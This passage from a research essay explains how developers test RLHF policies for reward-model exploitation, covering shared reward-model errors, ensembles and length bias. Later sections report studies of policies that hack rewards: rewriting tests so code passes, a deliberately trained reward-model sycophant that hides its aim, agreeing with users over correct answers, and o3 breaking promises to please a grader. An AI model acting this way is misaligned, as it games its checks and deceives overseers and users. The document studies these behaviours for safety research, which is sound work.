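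The smaller dataset also makes the test likely to overestimate exploitation in the final system, because reward models trained on fewer comparisons are easier to exploit. A developer could use the two halves to decide how far training can safely go and then train the final reward model on all the data, but no held-out preferences would remain to test the final policy. An uneven split would give the training reward model more data but leave less for the held-out one.

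### Old preferences and new ones

The raters in the original collection made their choices before the policy existed, which limits held-out preferences however the data is split. Anthropic's crowdworkers compared replies from a model trained to imitate a prompted assistant, and from versions of it that used an early reward model to pick the best of several replies. They had not seen any replies from the policies in the split-data experiment. If a policy develops a new habit, both reward models have to extrapolate to predict how people would judge it.

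Collecting new preferences on the current policy's responses gives raters a chance to see the exploit and reject it. Bai and colleagues did this later in their project, when they retrained their reward models about once a week. A reward model trained on new preferences can expose errors that both halves of the old data share, provided that the raters recognise them. But if the new model gives a lower score than the training model, the developer can't immediately tell whether the difference comes from new information about the policy's behaviour or from ordinary model-specific error. Scoring the same responses with a reward model trained on the held-out half of the old data helps to separate the two.

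Enough of the new pairs also have to differ in the habit being tested. Suppose a policy begins 60% of its replies with "Okay", as the counselling policy did. If both replies in each pair come from that policy, exactly one reply begins with the word in 48% of pairs, and raters can show whether they mind it. If the policy begins 99% of its replies that way, only 2% of pairs differ, so the new data contains little evidence about whether raters mind the habit. Pairing replies from the current policy with replies from an earlier snapshot avoids this, because the earlier snapshot still writes replies without the habit.

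Even when developers collect new preferences, raters who see one pair at a time may not mind a word that the policy overuses. New preferences can reveal exploits that are visible in a single comparison, but developers need to count phrases or read many responses together to find the others.

### Why a held-out reward model wears out

A reward model that is initially independent of the policy can lose that independence without anyone training on it, if developers use its scores to make decisions. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) analyses this problem for ordinary test sets. A test set gives an unbiased estimate of a model's performance when developers chose the model without looking at the test set. If they use it to tune settings, decide when to stop training or pick the best of many candidates, their choice depends on chance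 features of the test set, and the estimate becomes too favourable.

Suppose a developer saves 20 equally good checkpoints, and the held-out reward model's score for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 0.19 points too high on average. Neighbouring checkpoints are similar, so their errors would be correlated and the real effect would be smaller. But a developer who also compares dozens of settings for the learning rate and the KL penalty has many more chances to pick one whose score is too high by chance. Using more prompts would not help, because the same reward model makes the same errors on similar responses.

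Picking the checkpoint with the highest held-out score is another case of the optimizer's curse, because it favors checkpoints that the held-out model overrates. The winning checkpoint's held-out score is therefore no longer a fair estimate of its quality. Picking one checkpoint out of 20 still exploits the held-out model's errors far less than training against that model would, and the checkpoint may still be a sensible choice.

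The simplest remedy is to keep a third set of preferences, train another reward model on it, and use that model once, after all the decisions. But that leaves even less data for each model. Dwork and colleagues instead propose limiting what developers learn about the held-out data from each test, so that they have less to adapt to. In their method, Thresholdout, developers submit a result. If it agrees with the held-out data, they learn only that it agrees. If it doesn't, they get a figure with random noise added.

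Their related method, SparseValidate, suits reward models better because it allows any yes-or-no question about the held-out data, such as whether a reward model trained on that data would show a train-test gap of more than half a point. Suppose a developer asks this about 20 checkpoints in turn and stops at the first alarm. There are only 21 possible outcomes, because the alarm comes at one of the checkpoints or not at all. If chance variation in the held-out data would mislead the developer about any one policy, chosen beforehand, with a probability of at most 0.1%, then the risk over the whole procedure is at most 21 times that, or 2.1%. Publishing 20 exact scores would give no such limit. The guarantee covers only errors due to chance in sampling the held-out data, not errors that every sample of preferences would produce.

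### A recent example from Meta

Published reports from 2025 and 2026 in which a developer runs the strict version of the test are hard to find. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) comes close. It describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained the model mainly to keep people chatting. One reward model scores single responses and guides the reinforcement learning. Another compares two responses and picks the better one. Meta uses both to estimate how often a new version beats the old one, partly to limit reward hacking.

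The second model isn't a held-out reward model in the sense used here. Both models started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and learned from the same preference data, so they probably share many errors. Meta did keep the conversations used for evaluation separate from those used for training. It also calculated separate win rates for conversations with the public and conversations from internal testing.

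This second comparison suggested a problem with version 12. The reward models scored it above version 11 in 70.7% of cases on public conversations but only 43.7% on internal ones. In a seven-day test with randomly assigned users, engagement depth (roughly how much active users chatted) fell by 2.9% with version 12, after rising by 18.2% with version 11. Nie and colleagues conclude that the policy had overfitted to the public conversations, which supplied the reward model's training data.

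Changing the prompts revealed the problem without any new preferences. This takes less work than training a held-out reward model, but it works only when the exploit depends on the kind of conversation. A habit that scores well everywhere, like flattery, would have raised both win rates. Alternatively, version 12 may simply have got better at one kind of conversation at the expense of the other.

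Meta's earlier versions allow a rough comparison between the reward models and people. Human raters preferred each new version to the one before in 50.2% to 52.5% of cases, while the reward models favored it in 53.6% to 57.6%. Exploitation may explain part of the difference, but the reward models' win rates would be further from 50% even if the models matched the raters' average preferences exactly. This is because a reward model consistently picks the higher-scoring reply, however small the difference in scores, whereas people choose more randomly between similar replies.

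After version 12, Meta decided to keep reward-model win rates below 65%, and ideally around 60%. Engagement recovered in the next three versions, all of which stayed within the limit. The rule is plausible, but it is based mostly on one clear failure, and Meta changed other things between versions. Meta also now chooses its models partly by win rate, so a version with a 62% win rate has passed a test that its developers were trying to pass.

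## Why a new reward model may repeat the old one's errors

Anthropic split its comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. The two models learned from different pairs but had almost everything else in common. Their base models were pretrained on the same text, and the same crowdworkers labelled both halves under the same instructions. An error from one of these shared sources appears in both reward models, so it does not widen the train-test gap.

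### The same base model

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much the base model matters. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, changing only the random seed, which determined the initial weights and which sample of a large web corpus each copy read. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same labelled data, again changing only the seed, to get 25 reward models. They did this at three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, replying in conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness data, and summarising news articles accurately.

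On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models' accuracies typically varied by about one percentage point or less. Their scores differed much more on responses that one of them had selected. In the Reddit task, each reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, and the other reward models scored that summary. The table gives the average gain over an unselected summary, calculated from the scores that Eisenstein and colleagues list.

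| Reward model size | Gain on the model that selected | Gain on a model from the same pretraining run | Gain on a model from another pretraining run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 1.39 | 1.32 | 1.11 |
| 770 million | 2.12 | 1.96 | 1.56 |
| 3 billion | 2.21 | 1.96 | 1.68 |

At the largest size, switching to a model from another pretraining run produces a gap about twice as wide as switching to one from the same run. At the two smaller sizes, the gap is more than three times as wide. A developer who retrains a reward model from the same base model therefore misses much of the error that a different base model would expose. This comparison probably understates the base model's effect, because all five copies had the same architecture and were pretrained on samples of the same corpus.

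Eisenstein and colleagues think Anthropic's experiment may have understated how far the policy exploited its reward model, because the base models behind the experiment's two reward models had the same pretraining data.

### What ensembles can and cannot remove

An ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores developers combine during training. Combining scores removes only the errors that the models don't share, so a held-out model of the same kind would probably also miss the exploits that still work against an ensemble.

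In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained ensembles of five reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. They compared using the mean score, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which penalises disagreement. Suppose one reward model has a quirk that makes it give a bad response 6 points, while the other four give it 1. The mean is 2 and the lowest score is 1. The variance is 4, so with the multiplier of 0.5 that Coste and colleagues found best, the third method gives 0. A decent response that all five models score at 1.5 would rank below the bad one under the mean but above it under the other two methods. If all five models had the quirk, the bad response would get 6 points under every method.

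The conservative methods did very well when Coste and colleagues tested them in a simulation like that of Gao and colleagues. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels, and in some runs the researchers flipped a quarter of them at random to imitate disagreement between raters. With best-of-n sampling, neither conservative method over-optimised, even when choosing from 12,500 responses. The mean still over-optimised when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the conservative methods also needed a KL penalty, but 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably reduced quality.

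Eisenstein and colleagues got weaker results with human preferences. Ensembles helped, especially those whose members came from different pretraining runs. When 3-billion-parameter reward models chose the best of 64 Reddit summaries, the chosen summary beat one from the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that varied the fine-tuning seed, and 90.0% with one that varied the pretraining seed. But under reinforcement learning with the smallest reward models, quality fell with all three when the KL penalty was weak. Lowering the penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 reduced the policy's score, as measured by a larger reward model, by 1.39 points with the single model and by 0.45 with the ensemble that varied the pretraining seed.

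The policies had also picked up habits. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer specific claims has fewer chances to be wrong. These habits appeared with the ensemble and with its individual members. In conversation, the share of replies that contained lists rose to about half for the ensemble and for three of its five members. Only about 8% of replies in the preference data contained lists, and the share was about the same among preferred and rejected replies, so the raters had shown no obvious liking for lists. The reward models seem to have extrapolated from something else in the data, most of them in the same direction.

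The two studies mainly differ in what counts as an error. In the simulation, the gold model defines quality, so a smaller model that learns its preference for long answers has made no error. The random label flips do not favour any style, whereas human raters' mistakes often do. Most of the error in the simulation was therefore the kind that ensembles can remove. Eisenstein and colleagues also trained each policy roughly to convergence, and argue that scores taken partway through a run, as in the simulation, may come from policies that have not yet fully exploited the reward model.

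Later research has mostly focused on reducing the computing power that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles whose members share one network and differ only in the final scoring layer, ensembles that add a small set of trainable weights for each member, and methods that average the weights of several reward models into one model. But members that share a network have more errors in common.

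### The same preference data

Eisenstein and colleagues scored their policies with two evaluators. One was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data as the training reward models. The other was PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on that data, which they prompted to choose the better response. With PaLM 2 as the judge, more of the reinforcement learning runs showed quality falling as the policy moved away from its starting point. They conclude that an evaluator trained on the same preferences can overestimate how good a policy is.

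One error that reward models share is a preference for long answers. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traces this preference from the training data to the trained language model. In WebGPT, a set of 19,600 human comparisons of answers to questions, a rule that always picks the longer answer agrees with the rater 55.7% of the time. That is only slightly better than chance, yet the scores of a reward model trained on this data correlated with length at 0.72 among answers to the same question. During reinforcement learning, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in score remained.

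They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewards answers close to a target length. The resulting policy beat the starting policy 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a policy trained with the real reward model. Language models judged the answers, and they may favour long ones themselves. But they were not simply picking the longest text, because the starting policy's longest answer out of eight won only 48% of the time, although it was longer on average than the answers of the policy trained on length.

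Splitting WebGPT at random would not remove this error from either half. Each half would have 9,800 comparisons, and the share won by the longer answer would typically vary by only half a percentage point between random halves, so both would favour longer answers to almost the same degree. If only 40 pairs in each half differed in whether the answer opens with "Okay", the share won by the "Okay" answer would typically vary by about eight points, so a chance preference for the word in one half might well be missing or reversed in the other. A random split therefore exposes preferences that arise by chance in small samples, but not patterns that run through the whole dataset.

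Using an entirely different dataset may not prevent a bias toward length either. Picking the longer answer agrees with the label 59.6% of the time in a set of technical answers ranked by upvotes, and 63.1% in a set that a language model generated. Some of this preference is legitimate, since a longer answer may contain more information, but a reward model can learn to value length even where it adds nothing.

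Singhal and colleagues tried to remove the length bias by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. For the technical answers, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.55 to about −0.1, but accuracy also fell, from 70% to 62%. For WebGPT, accuracy dropped to 52.6%, barely above chance. For the generated data, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. The reward models had low confidence on most pairs, and in most of the pairs they ranked confidently, the longer answer was the preferred one. The models may therefore have learned to score longer answers higher from a few easy examples.

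Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for other shortcuts of this kind. They trained 25 copies of a reward model on different subsets of users, so that each pair of answers was in the training data of 20 copies but not the other five. They could then compare how well the model ranked a pair with and without having trained on it. Their first dataset, PRISM, contains answers from 21 chatbots, and the reward models learned to favour the styles of the more popular ones. When a rater had preferred the answer from a less popular chatbot, the models did much worse if they hadn't trained on that pair. The models also favoured longer answers and had to memorise the pairs in which the shorter one won.

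Two reward models trained on random halves of the data memorise different exceptions, but neither has memorised anything about the policy's new responses. On those responses, both rely on the same rules, such as preferring longer answers, so the held-out test can miss errors that those rules cause.

Verhoeven and colleagues found that, in their second dataset, the reward models did noticeably worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. These users discussed similar topics to the others and their English was no worse, but nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment. A random split would put both waves in both halves. The researchers recommend testing reward models on data from user groups or chatbots that are entirely absent from the training data. Their results are associations and don't prove what causes the reward models' scores. The estimates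 are also noisy because there were only five copies for each unseen pair.

Public benchmarks can have the same flaws as training data. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automated search for simple features that predict the preferred answer in RewardBench 2, a common test of reward models. Formatting with headers predicted the label in the section on factual accuracy, and apologetic refusals predicted it perfectly in the section on safety. The search covered only the data, so it does not show that reward models use these features. But a developer who picks a held-out model for its high benchmark score could choose one that has learned the same shortcuts as the training reward model.

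### The same raters

Sometimes the reward model predicts people's choices correctly but the people are wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether training makes this more common. The researchers trained some policies to answer questions about long stories and argue for their answers, and another to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct and ten minutes to judge each program. Both tasks had known solutions, so the researchers could count how often people accepted wrong answers or programs.

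Training with a reward model that had learned from judgements on the same task raised the share of wrong answers to the story questions that people accepted from 41.0% to 65.1%. With a reward model that had learned from general chatbot preferences, the share rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The policies became hardly more accurate. After training with the reward model that had learned from judgements on the story questions, people misjudged 58.5% of the answers, which is worse than random guessing. A held-out reward model trained on new judgements collected in the same way would tend to learn to approve wrong answers.

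The trained policies argued more convincingly. They made up statistics and consistently defended one answer, whereas the starting policy sometimes switched sides halfway through. The programs became harder to read, so people relied more on running their own tests, and some incorrect programs passed all of those tests. The programming policy was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which the researchers chose because people checking programs tend to write simple tests. The programming result is therefore evidence that a policy can exploit the way people check its work even when its reward doesn't come from a learned reward model.

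The question-answering results have a serious weakness. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories off after a few hundred tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the stories. A policy in this setup could therefore learn to sound right even though it had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

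They reran the training with the general reward model, using a newer base model, full stories and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they went back to the shortened stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not test the other reward model or repeat the study with people.

These faults make the experiment poor evidence about how often ordinary training produces misleading answers. They matter less to the question of whether new labels can correct a policy that already misleads people, because the people in the study did accept more of the policy's wrong answers. The faults also suggest that reward models can share errors when they lack the same information. A second reward model that cannot see the story would also have to judge by plausibility, even if perfect raters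 labeled its training data.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has happened in deployed systems that learned from users' feedback. They consider feedback from paid annotators importantly different. The sycophantic GPT-4o update illustrates the problem with user feedback. If OpenAI had trained a held-out reward model on the choices of the users who preferred the update in A/B tests, that model would presumably have favoured it too, even if OpenAI had kept those choices entirely out of the language model's training.

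### Weaknesses that current reward models share

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough picture of how much separately built reward models have in common. Its benchmark, RewardHackBench, has 1,203 pairs of a good and a flawed response, covering 13 kinds of exploit. For the pairs about law, policy and compliance, lawyers drafted or revised the good responses, and a language model rewrote each one with a specific flaw, keeping the length almost the same. Law students then checked these pairs. The other pairs came from an existing benchmark.

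Liu and colleagues tested eight open reward models with 0.6 billion to 20 billion parameters. On average, the models scored the good response higher in 68% to 84% of pairs, but the results varied widely between exploits. The table shows five of the exploits.

| Exploit (benchmark label) | Lowest result | Highest result | Models below 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A form of fake or unsupported authority (A1) | 34% | 98% | 2 of 8 |
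| A form of broken reasoning (B1) | 46% | 79% | 7 of 8 |
| Another form of broken reasoning (B2) | 87% | 100% | 0 of 8 |
| Removing necessary caveats (C3) | 21% | 77% | 4 of 8 |
| Answering a different question (D1) | 45% | 90% | 5 of 8 |

If a policy learned to cite fake authorities, a well-chosen second reward model would probably detect it, because several of the eight almost always scored the honest answer higher. The first form of broken reasoning would be much harder to catch this way, because even the best model scored the flawed answer higher about 20% of the time, and the other seven did so at least 30% of the time.

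Comparing individual models suggests that base models are only part of the explanation. GRM-Llama-3.2 and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2 both have 3 billion parameters and, judging by their names, both started from Llama 3.2. Yet their scores differ by an average of 16 percentage points per exploit, and on removed caveats one scores 21% and the other 76%. RM-Mistral and FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM started from different companies' base models but differ by only 5 points on average, the smallest difference between any two of the eight models. Similar training data would explain that. Two pairs are far too few to be conclusive, but a developer should not assume that two reward models are independent just because their base models differ.

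The benchmark is a limited guide to the held-out test because it reports how often each model fails on each kind of exploit, not whether two models fail on the same responses. Its flawed answers came from deliberate rewriting and from an older benchmark, and a policy in training may find other kinds of flaws.

### Making the held-out model more independent

Developers can change the held-out model in several ways, and each deals with a different source of shared error.

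| Change | Shared errors it can expose | Shared errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Another base model | Habits from pretraining, including how a network extrapolates to unfamiliar text | Patterns in the preference data, such as a preference for length |
| Other raters | The tastes of one group or one wave of recruitment | Mistakes that most people make |
| Other instructions, more time or better tools | Mistakes due to haste or a failure to check | Mistakes that careful checking does not reveal |
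| More information for the reward model | Rewards for claims that it had no means of checking | Errors in the labels |
| New comparisons of the current policy's responses | Wrong guesses about habits that earlier raters never saw | Flaws that the new raters also miss |

New crowdworkers would probably favour replies with broken web links, as Anthropic's did, unless their instructions told them to click the links. The correct answers to the story questions came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. If similar groups judged the trained policy's answers, a reward model that could also read the story would have a fair chance of learning to reject the misleading ones.

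These changes work best together. For instance, expert raters can reject the policy's new habits only if they compare its current responses. Using a different base model is usually the easiest change, because it needs no new labels, but the resulting reward model still only predicts what the original raters would have chosen. Correcting their mistakes requires people or tools that can judge the responses better than the original raters did.

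Every change also makes the gap harder to interpret, because differences in standards or accuracy can widen it too. A developer can estimate the effect of these differences with a second policy that never trained against either reward model, such as one fine-tuned on good human-written answers. Suppose this policy gains 1.0 points under the training reward model and 0.7 under the held-out one. The policy had no opportunity to exploit the training reward model, so the 0.3-point difference must come from something else. If the policy under test gains 2.0 and 0.9 points, the same 30% shortfall would account for 0.6 of its 1.1-point gap. The remaining 0.5 would be a better estimate of exploitation, but still a rough one, because the two policies write different kinds of responses.

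Making the changes one at a time also helps. In the Reddit task with 3-billion-parameter reward models, a second model that differed only in its fine-tuning seed scored the selected summaries about 0.25 points lower than the model that had chosen them. A model from another pretraining run scored them about 0.28 points lower still. A developer could next try a model trained on other raters' choices, then one trained on new comparisons of the current policy's responses. A large drop at one step would indicate where the policy's undeserved points come from. For instance, if the score falls only when the raters change, testing with another base model would not have revealed the problem.

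## Policies that learn to exploit reward models in general

The train-test gap exposes a habit such as opening replies with "Okay" if the held-out reward model does not share the error behind it. But training might also teach a policy the broader habit of doing whatever it expects its grader to reward. Such a policy could exploit a reward model it had never trained against once it learned that model's errors, even if the reward model used in training had none of the same errors.

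A policy that has learned to exploit reward models in general is like a student who finds out what each new teacher likes, rather than one who writes long essays because a single teacher liked them. Changing teachers stops the student who writes long essays from earning undeserved marks, but the other student only needs time to learn the new teacher's preferences.

### A policy trained to please reward models

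In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a policy of the second kind so that other researchers could practise finding hidden aims. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, they call it a reward-model sycophant, meaning a model that does whatever it believes reward models rate highly. They say a model has an aim if it acts consistently with that aim in many settings, including some it did not meet in training.

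Researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on 522,670 synthetic documents, such as news articles, paper abstracts and company memos, about a fictional Oxford study that had found 52 errors in reward models across the industry. For example, reward models supposedly favoured recipes with chocolate in them, however unsuitable, and numbers with a needless decimal place ("August has 31.0 days"). The documents stressed that users did not share these preferences. Training raised the average probability that the model gave to the correct answers on multiple-choice questions about the study from 42% to 90%, but it hardly changed the model's own replies.

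Next, the researchers trained the model to exploit 47 of the 52 errors. To produce demonstrations, they told the model to maximise its reward-model score, let it plan each reply in private notes, and then deleted the instruction and the notes. They fine-tuned the model on about 74,000 of these examples, then ran 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The reward came from a simulated reward model, in which another Claude model checked which of the 47 errors a reply exploited, and the reply earned points for each. Replies lost many points for admitting that reward-model errors affect a language model's behaviour, which taught the policy to hide its aim.

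Four of the other five errors were giving higher scores to colour words in Spanish replies, compliments in Chinese replies, extra verses about the task after a poem, and advice to call the emergency services at the end of legal discussions. The fifth was giving lower scores to any mention of climate change. The researchers tried to remove every demonstration where one of these five could apply, then measured how often the policy exploited each error when it could.

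| Stage | 47 trained errors | 5 held-out errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After the demonstrations | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The rates start above zero because an ordinary model also puts chocolate in some recipes. The rise in the last column matters because no stage of training deliberately rewarded those five behaviours.

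A further test used reward model errors that did not appear in training. The policy received five news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered preference of reward models, such as for the word "riveting" or for references to Harry Potter. The policy then answered a question about one of the other articles. To check whether it had merely become more suggestible, the researchers also ran versions in which the article attributed the preference to mathematicians, physicists, academic reviewers or people learning English. The original Haiku was about as likely to adopt a preference attributed to reward models as one attributed to these groups. During training, the policy became increasingly likely to adopt preferences attributed to reward models in particular.

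### How well the result holds up

While checking the demonstrations by hand, Marks and colleagues found a few that exploited held-out errors. They repeated the training without the documents, and exploitation of the held-out errors rose only from 17% to 20%, so most of the original rise depended on the documents. This does not quite rule out contamination, because the documents may have made it easier to learn from the faulty demonstrations, and the policy trained without them also learned the 47 trained exploits less well.

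Another run kept the documents but skipped the demonstrations. Exploitation of the held-out errors still rose, but the researchers did not filter replies during reinforcement learning in this run, so a reply that exploited both a trained error and a held-out one would have reinforced both. The news-article test avoids this problem because its errors were new. But exploitation in that test also rose somewhat without the documents, and Marks and colleagues are unsure why.

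Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with the same documents. They replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. They paired the responses that exploited the most errors with those that exploited the fewest, and removed any data in which one of the five held-out errors applied. The policy again learned to exploit the held-out errors.

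Fine-tuning on high-scoring responses alone did not produce this effect in Llama, although in the original study the demonstrations alone had raised exploitation of the held-out errors from 20% to 34%. Either contamination of the original demonstrations or the change of model might explain the difference. The replication is not fully independent, because it uses the original study's documents and shares several of its researchers.

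Sheshadri and colleagues also analyzed the policy with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. One feature became active when the policy quoted a country's population for no reason, recommended films nobody had asked about, or urged users to vote. The same feature was active on the synthetic documents. A common mechanism behind the exploits would explain this. But in the original Llama the feature is also active on chemistry and other technical text, and the researchers did not report switching it off to see whether the exploits stopped.

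Together, the two studies are good evidence that a language model can learn to exploit reward models in general. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers taught the policy about the errors and then rewarded it for using that knowledge. The documents also stated the connection between the behaviours and reward models. In ordinary training, a policy would have to learn both the errors and the connection from scattered evidence.

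The planted errors were also fictional, so the policy aimed to exploit reward models in general but had false information about them. Marks and colleagues left real reward models out of the training signal because they penalise responses that exploit the planted errors. A held-out reward model trained on ordinary human preferences would therefore probably have given this policy low scores.

Low scores would not have revealed the policy's aim, though. Four teams who knew nothing about the training tried to find out why the policy behaved oddly. The three that could search its training data succeeded, taking between 1.5 and 31 researcher-hours. The fourth, which could only talk to the policy, failed after more than 70 hours.

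### Exploits that spread to other tasks

Two studies from 2026 test whether exploitation spreads when nobody has taught the policy about graders' errors. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task in which the policy has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The policy writes the expression into one file, and a test in a second file checks it. Because the policy can edit both files, it can also change the target or rewrite the test to accept anything.

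The researchers first fine-tuned several open models on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which roughly 1.2% happened to cheat. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning, using the test result as the reward. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96% of problems, almost always by rewriting the test.

They then gave the trained models HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, with up to three tests per problem visible. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, a language-model monitor counted those that hard-coded the expected answers. The share rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. For Qwen3-8B, it was still 3% after the fine-tuning and reached 17% only after reinforcement learning, so imitation of the cheating examples cannot fully explain the increase.

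The evidence does not fully support Khalifa and colleagues' conclusion that the models had learned a disposition to exploit proxy rewards. They base it on the models cheating in a different way on each task, but the tasks were similar. Both are coding tasks that reward passing a test, and the HumanEval problems came in the same file layout as the training task. The monitor's criteria covered only hard-coding, so the change in method partly reflects what the monitor was designed to detect. Its agreement with human labels was also only moderate to good (a kappa of 0.60 to 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

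The cheating rate counts only solutions that pass the visible tests, so it rises when a model loses the ability to solve problems honestly, even if the model cheats no more often than before. At a rate of 4%, there are 24 honest passes for every cheat, and at 41% there are only 1.4, so honest passes would have to fall by 94% to explain the whole rise for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. A fall that large seems unlikely on easy problems, but a smaller one could explain part of the rise. Penalising cheating on the number task lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating rate on HumanEval from 38% to as low as 15%. This links cheating on HumanEval to cheating on the number task, although the penalty also preserved the model's honest problem-solving on the number task.

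Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) report a wider spread of reward hacking, between code and conversation, in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They trained policies to find exploits in a fixed reward model. One policy trained only on programming tasks, where it could hard-code answers or tamper with tests. Its rate of sycophancy, defined here as giving up a correct answer when the user disagreed, rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. Conversely, training on sycophancy raised cheating on code from 4.2% to 28.3%.

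These figures compare each policy with the model it was trained from. They don't show how much of the change comes from exploitation and how much from reinforcement learning in general, which can damage other abilities, including the ability to defend a correct answer. A better comparison would be a policy trained for as long on the same programming tasks but rewarded only for honest solutions. The policies also earned points for evading a detector, so they had practice in making bad answers look good, which ordinary policies get only indirectly. A learned reward model also scores the whole reply, so if it gave higher scores to agreeable wording in answers about code, the programming run was also rewarding a form of sycophancy.

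That last explanation fits spread in the opposite direction less well, since agreeing with users offers no practice in tampering with tests. The detectors used the reward model's internal activity to identify exploits. A detector trained on sycophancy worked fairly well on padded answers, and vice versa, but detectors did little better than chance between code and the other two kinds of exploit. Yet exploitation spread most from code, so the spread probably doesn't come from the exploits looking alike to the reward model, and a change in the policy is the more likely cause. But that change could be a general tendency to take shortcuts, which need not involve any information about the grader.

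### Telling a habit from a general aim

One can distinguish a habit from an attempt to please the grader by telling the policy that its grader's preferences have changed. A habit should persist, while a policy that aims to please its grader should change its behaviour to match the new preferences.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The easiest way to change those beliefs is to tell the model in the prompt what the grader rewards, but a capable model may not believe it, or may recognise the prompt as a test and do what it thinks the testers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues therefore change the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents.

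Researchers train two copies of a model on different sets of documents. One set might describe a grader that prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, and company leaders who prefer ordinary loops. The other set reverses the two preferences. Both copies are trained on documents that mention both styles, so exposure to a style should not by itself make them differ. If the first copy then uses many more list comprehensions than the second, beliefs about the grader affect the model's code more than beliefs about the leaders do.

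Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI applied this to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 that had gone through reinforcement learning for capabilities but no safety training. Over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's preference influenced the model more, on average, as training went on. When the documents instead contrasted the preferences of users and company leaders, or of either group and an unrelated authority, the difference changed comparatively little. These comparisons are a useful control because the difference would have grown in them too if later versions had merely become better at absorbing documents.

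In another test, the model was asked to promise a supervisor that it would not do something, and the task was then made impossible to complete without breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completing the task | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

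The late version already broke its promise at a rate close to 87% before reading any documents, so almost all of the effect comes from the documents about a grader that rewards honesty. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because both repeatedly mentioned honesty. Using only one set would have been misleading here, which is a good reason to always compare two.

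Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests. Other researchers had trained it, so the method could not have been tailored to it. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. This is better evidence than either cross-task study provides that learning to exploit one grader can make a policy more responsive to graders in general, because the experiment measures how the model responds to information about the grader. Højmark and colleagues used planted documents only to measure the model's aim of satisfying the grader, whereas in Anthropic's study the documents helped to create that aim.

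The evidence comes mostly from coding and tool-use tasks, where a program typically decides the reward. Højmark and colleagues say that reward-seeking can depend on the context, and that a model might reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training environments but rely on simple habits in ordinary chat. It is unknown whether a policy trained on counsellors' preferences would behave like the late o3.

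Reading the model's written reasoning cannot replace these tests. In evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of cases but acted to satisfy it in 39% to 42%.

### What a held-out reward model would show

The held-out test scores the same responses with both reward models, so a policy cannot write one response for the training reward model and another for the held-out one. A policy's aim of exploiting reward models in general therefore changes the result only through the information it has when it writes. In the hypothetical cases below, every policy's true quality has improved by 1 point, and exploiting an error adds 0.8 points to the score from any reward model that has that error.

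| Policy | Training reward model | Held-out reward model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit that exploits an error of the training model | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
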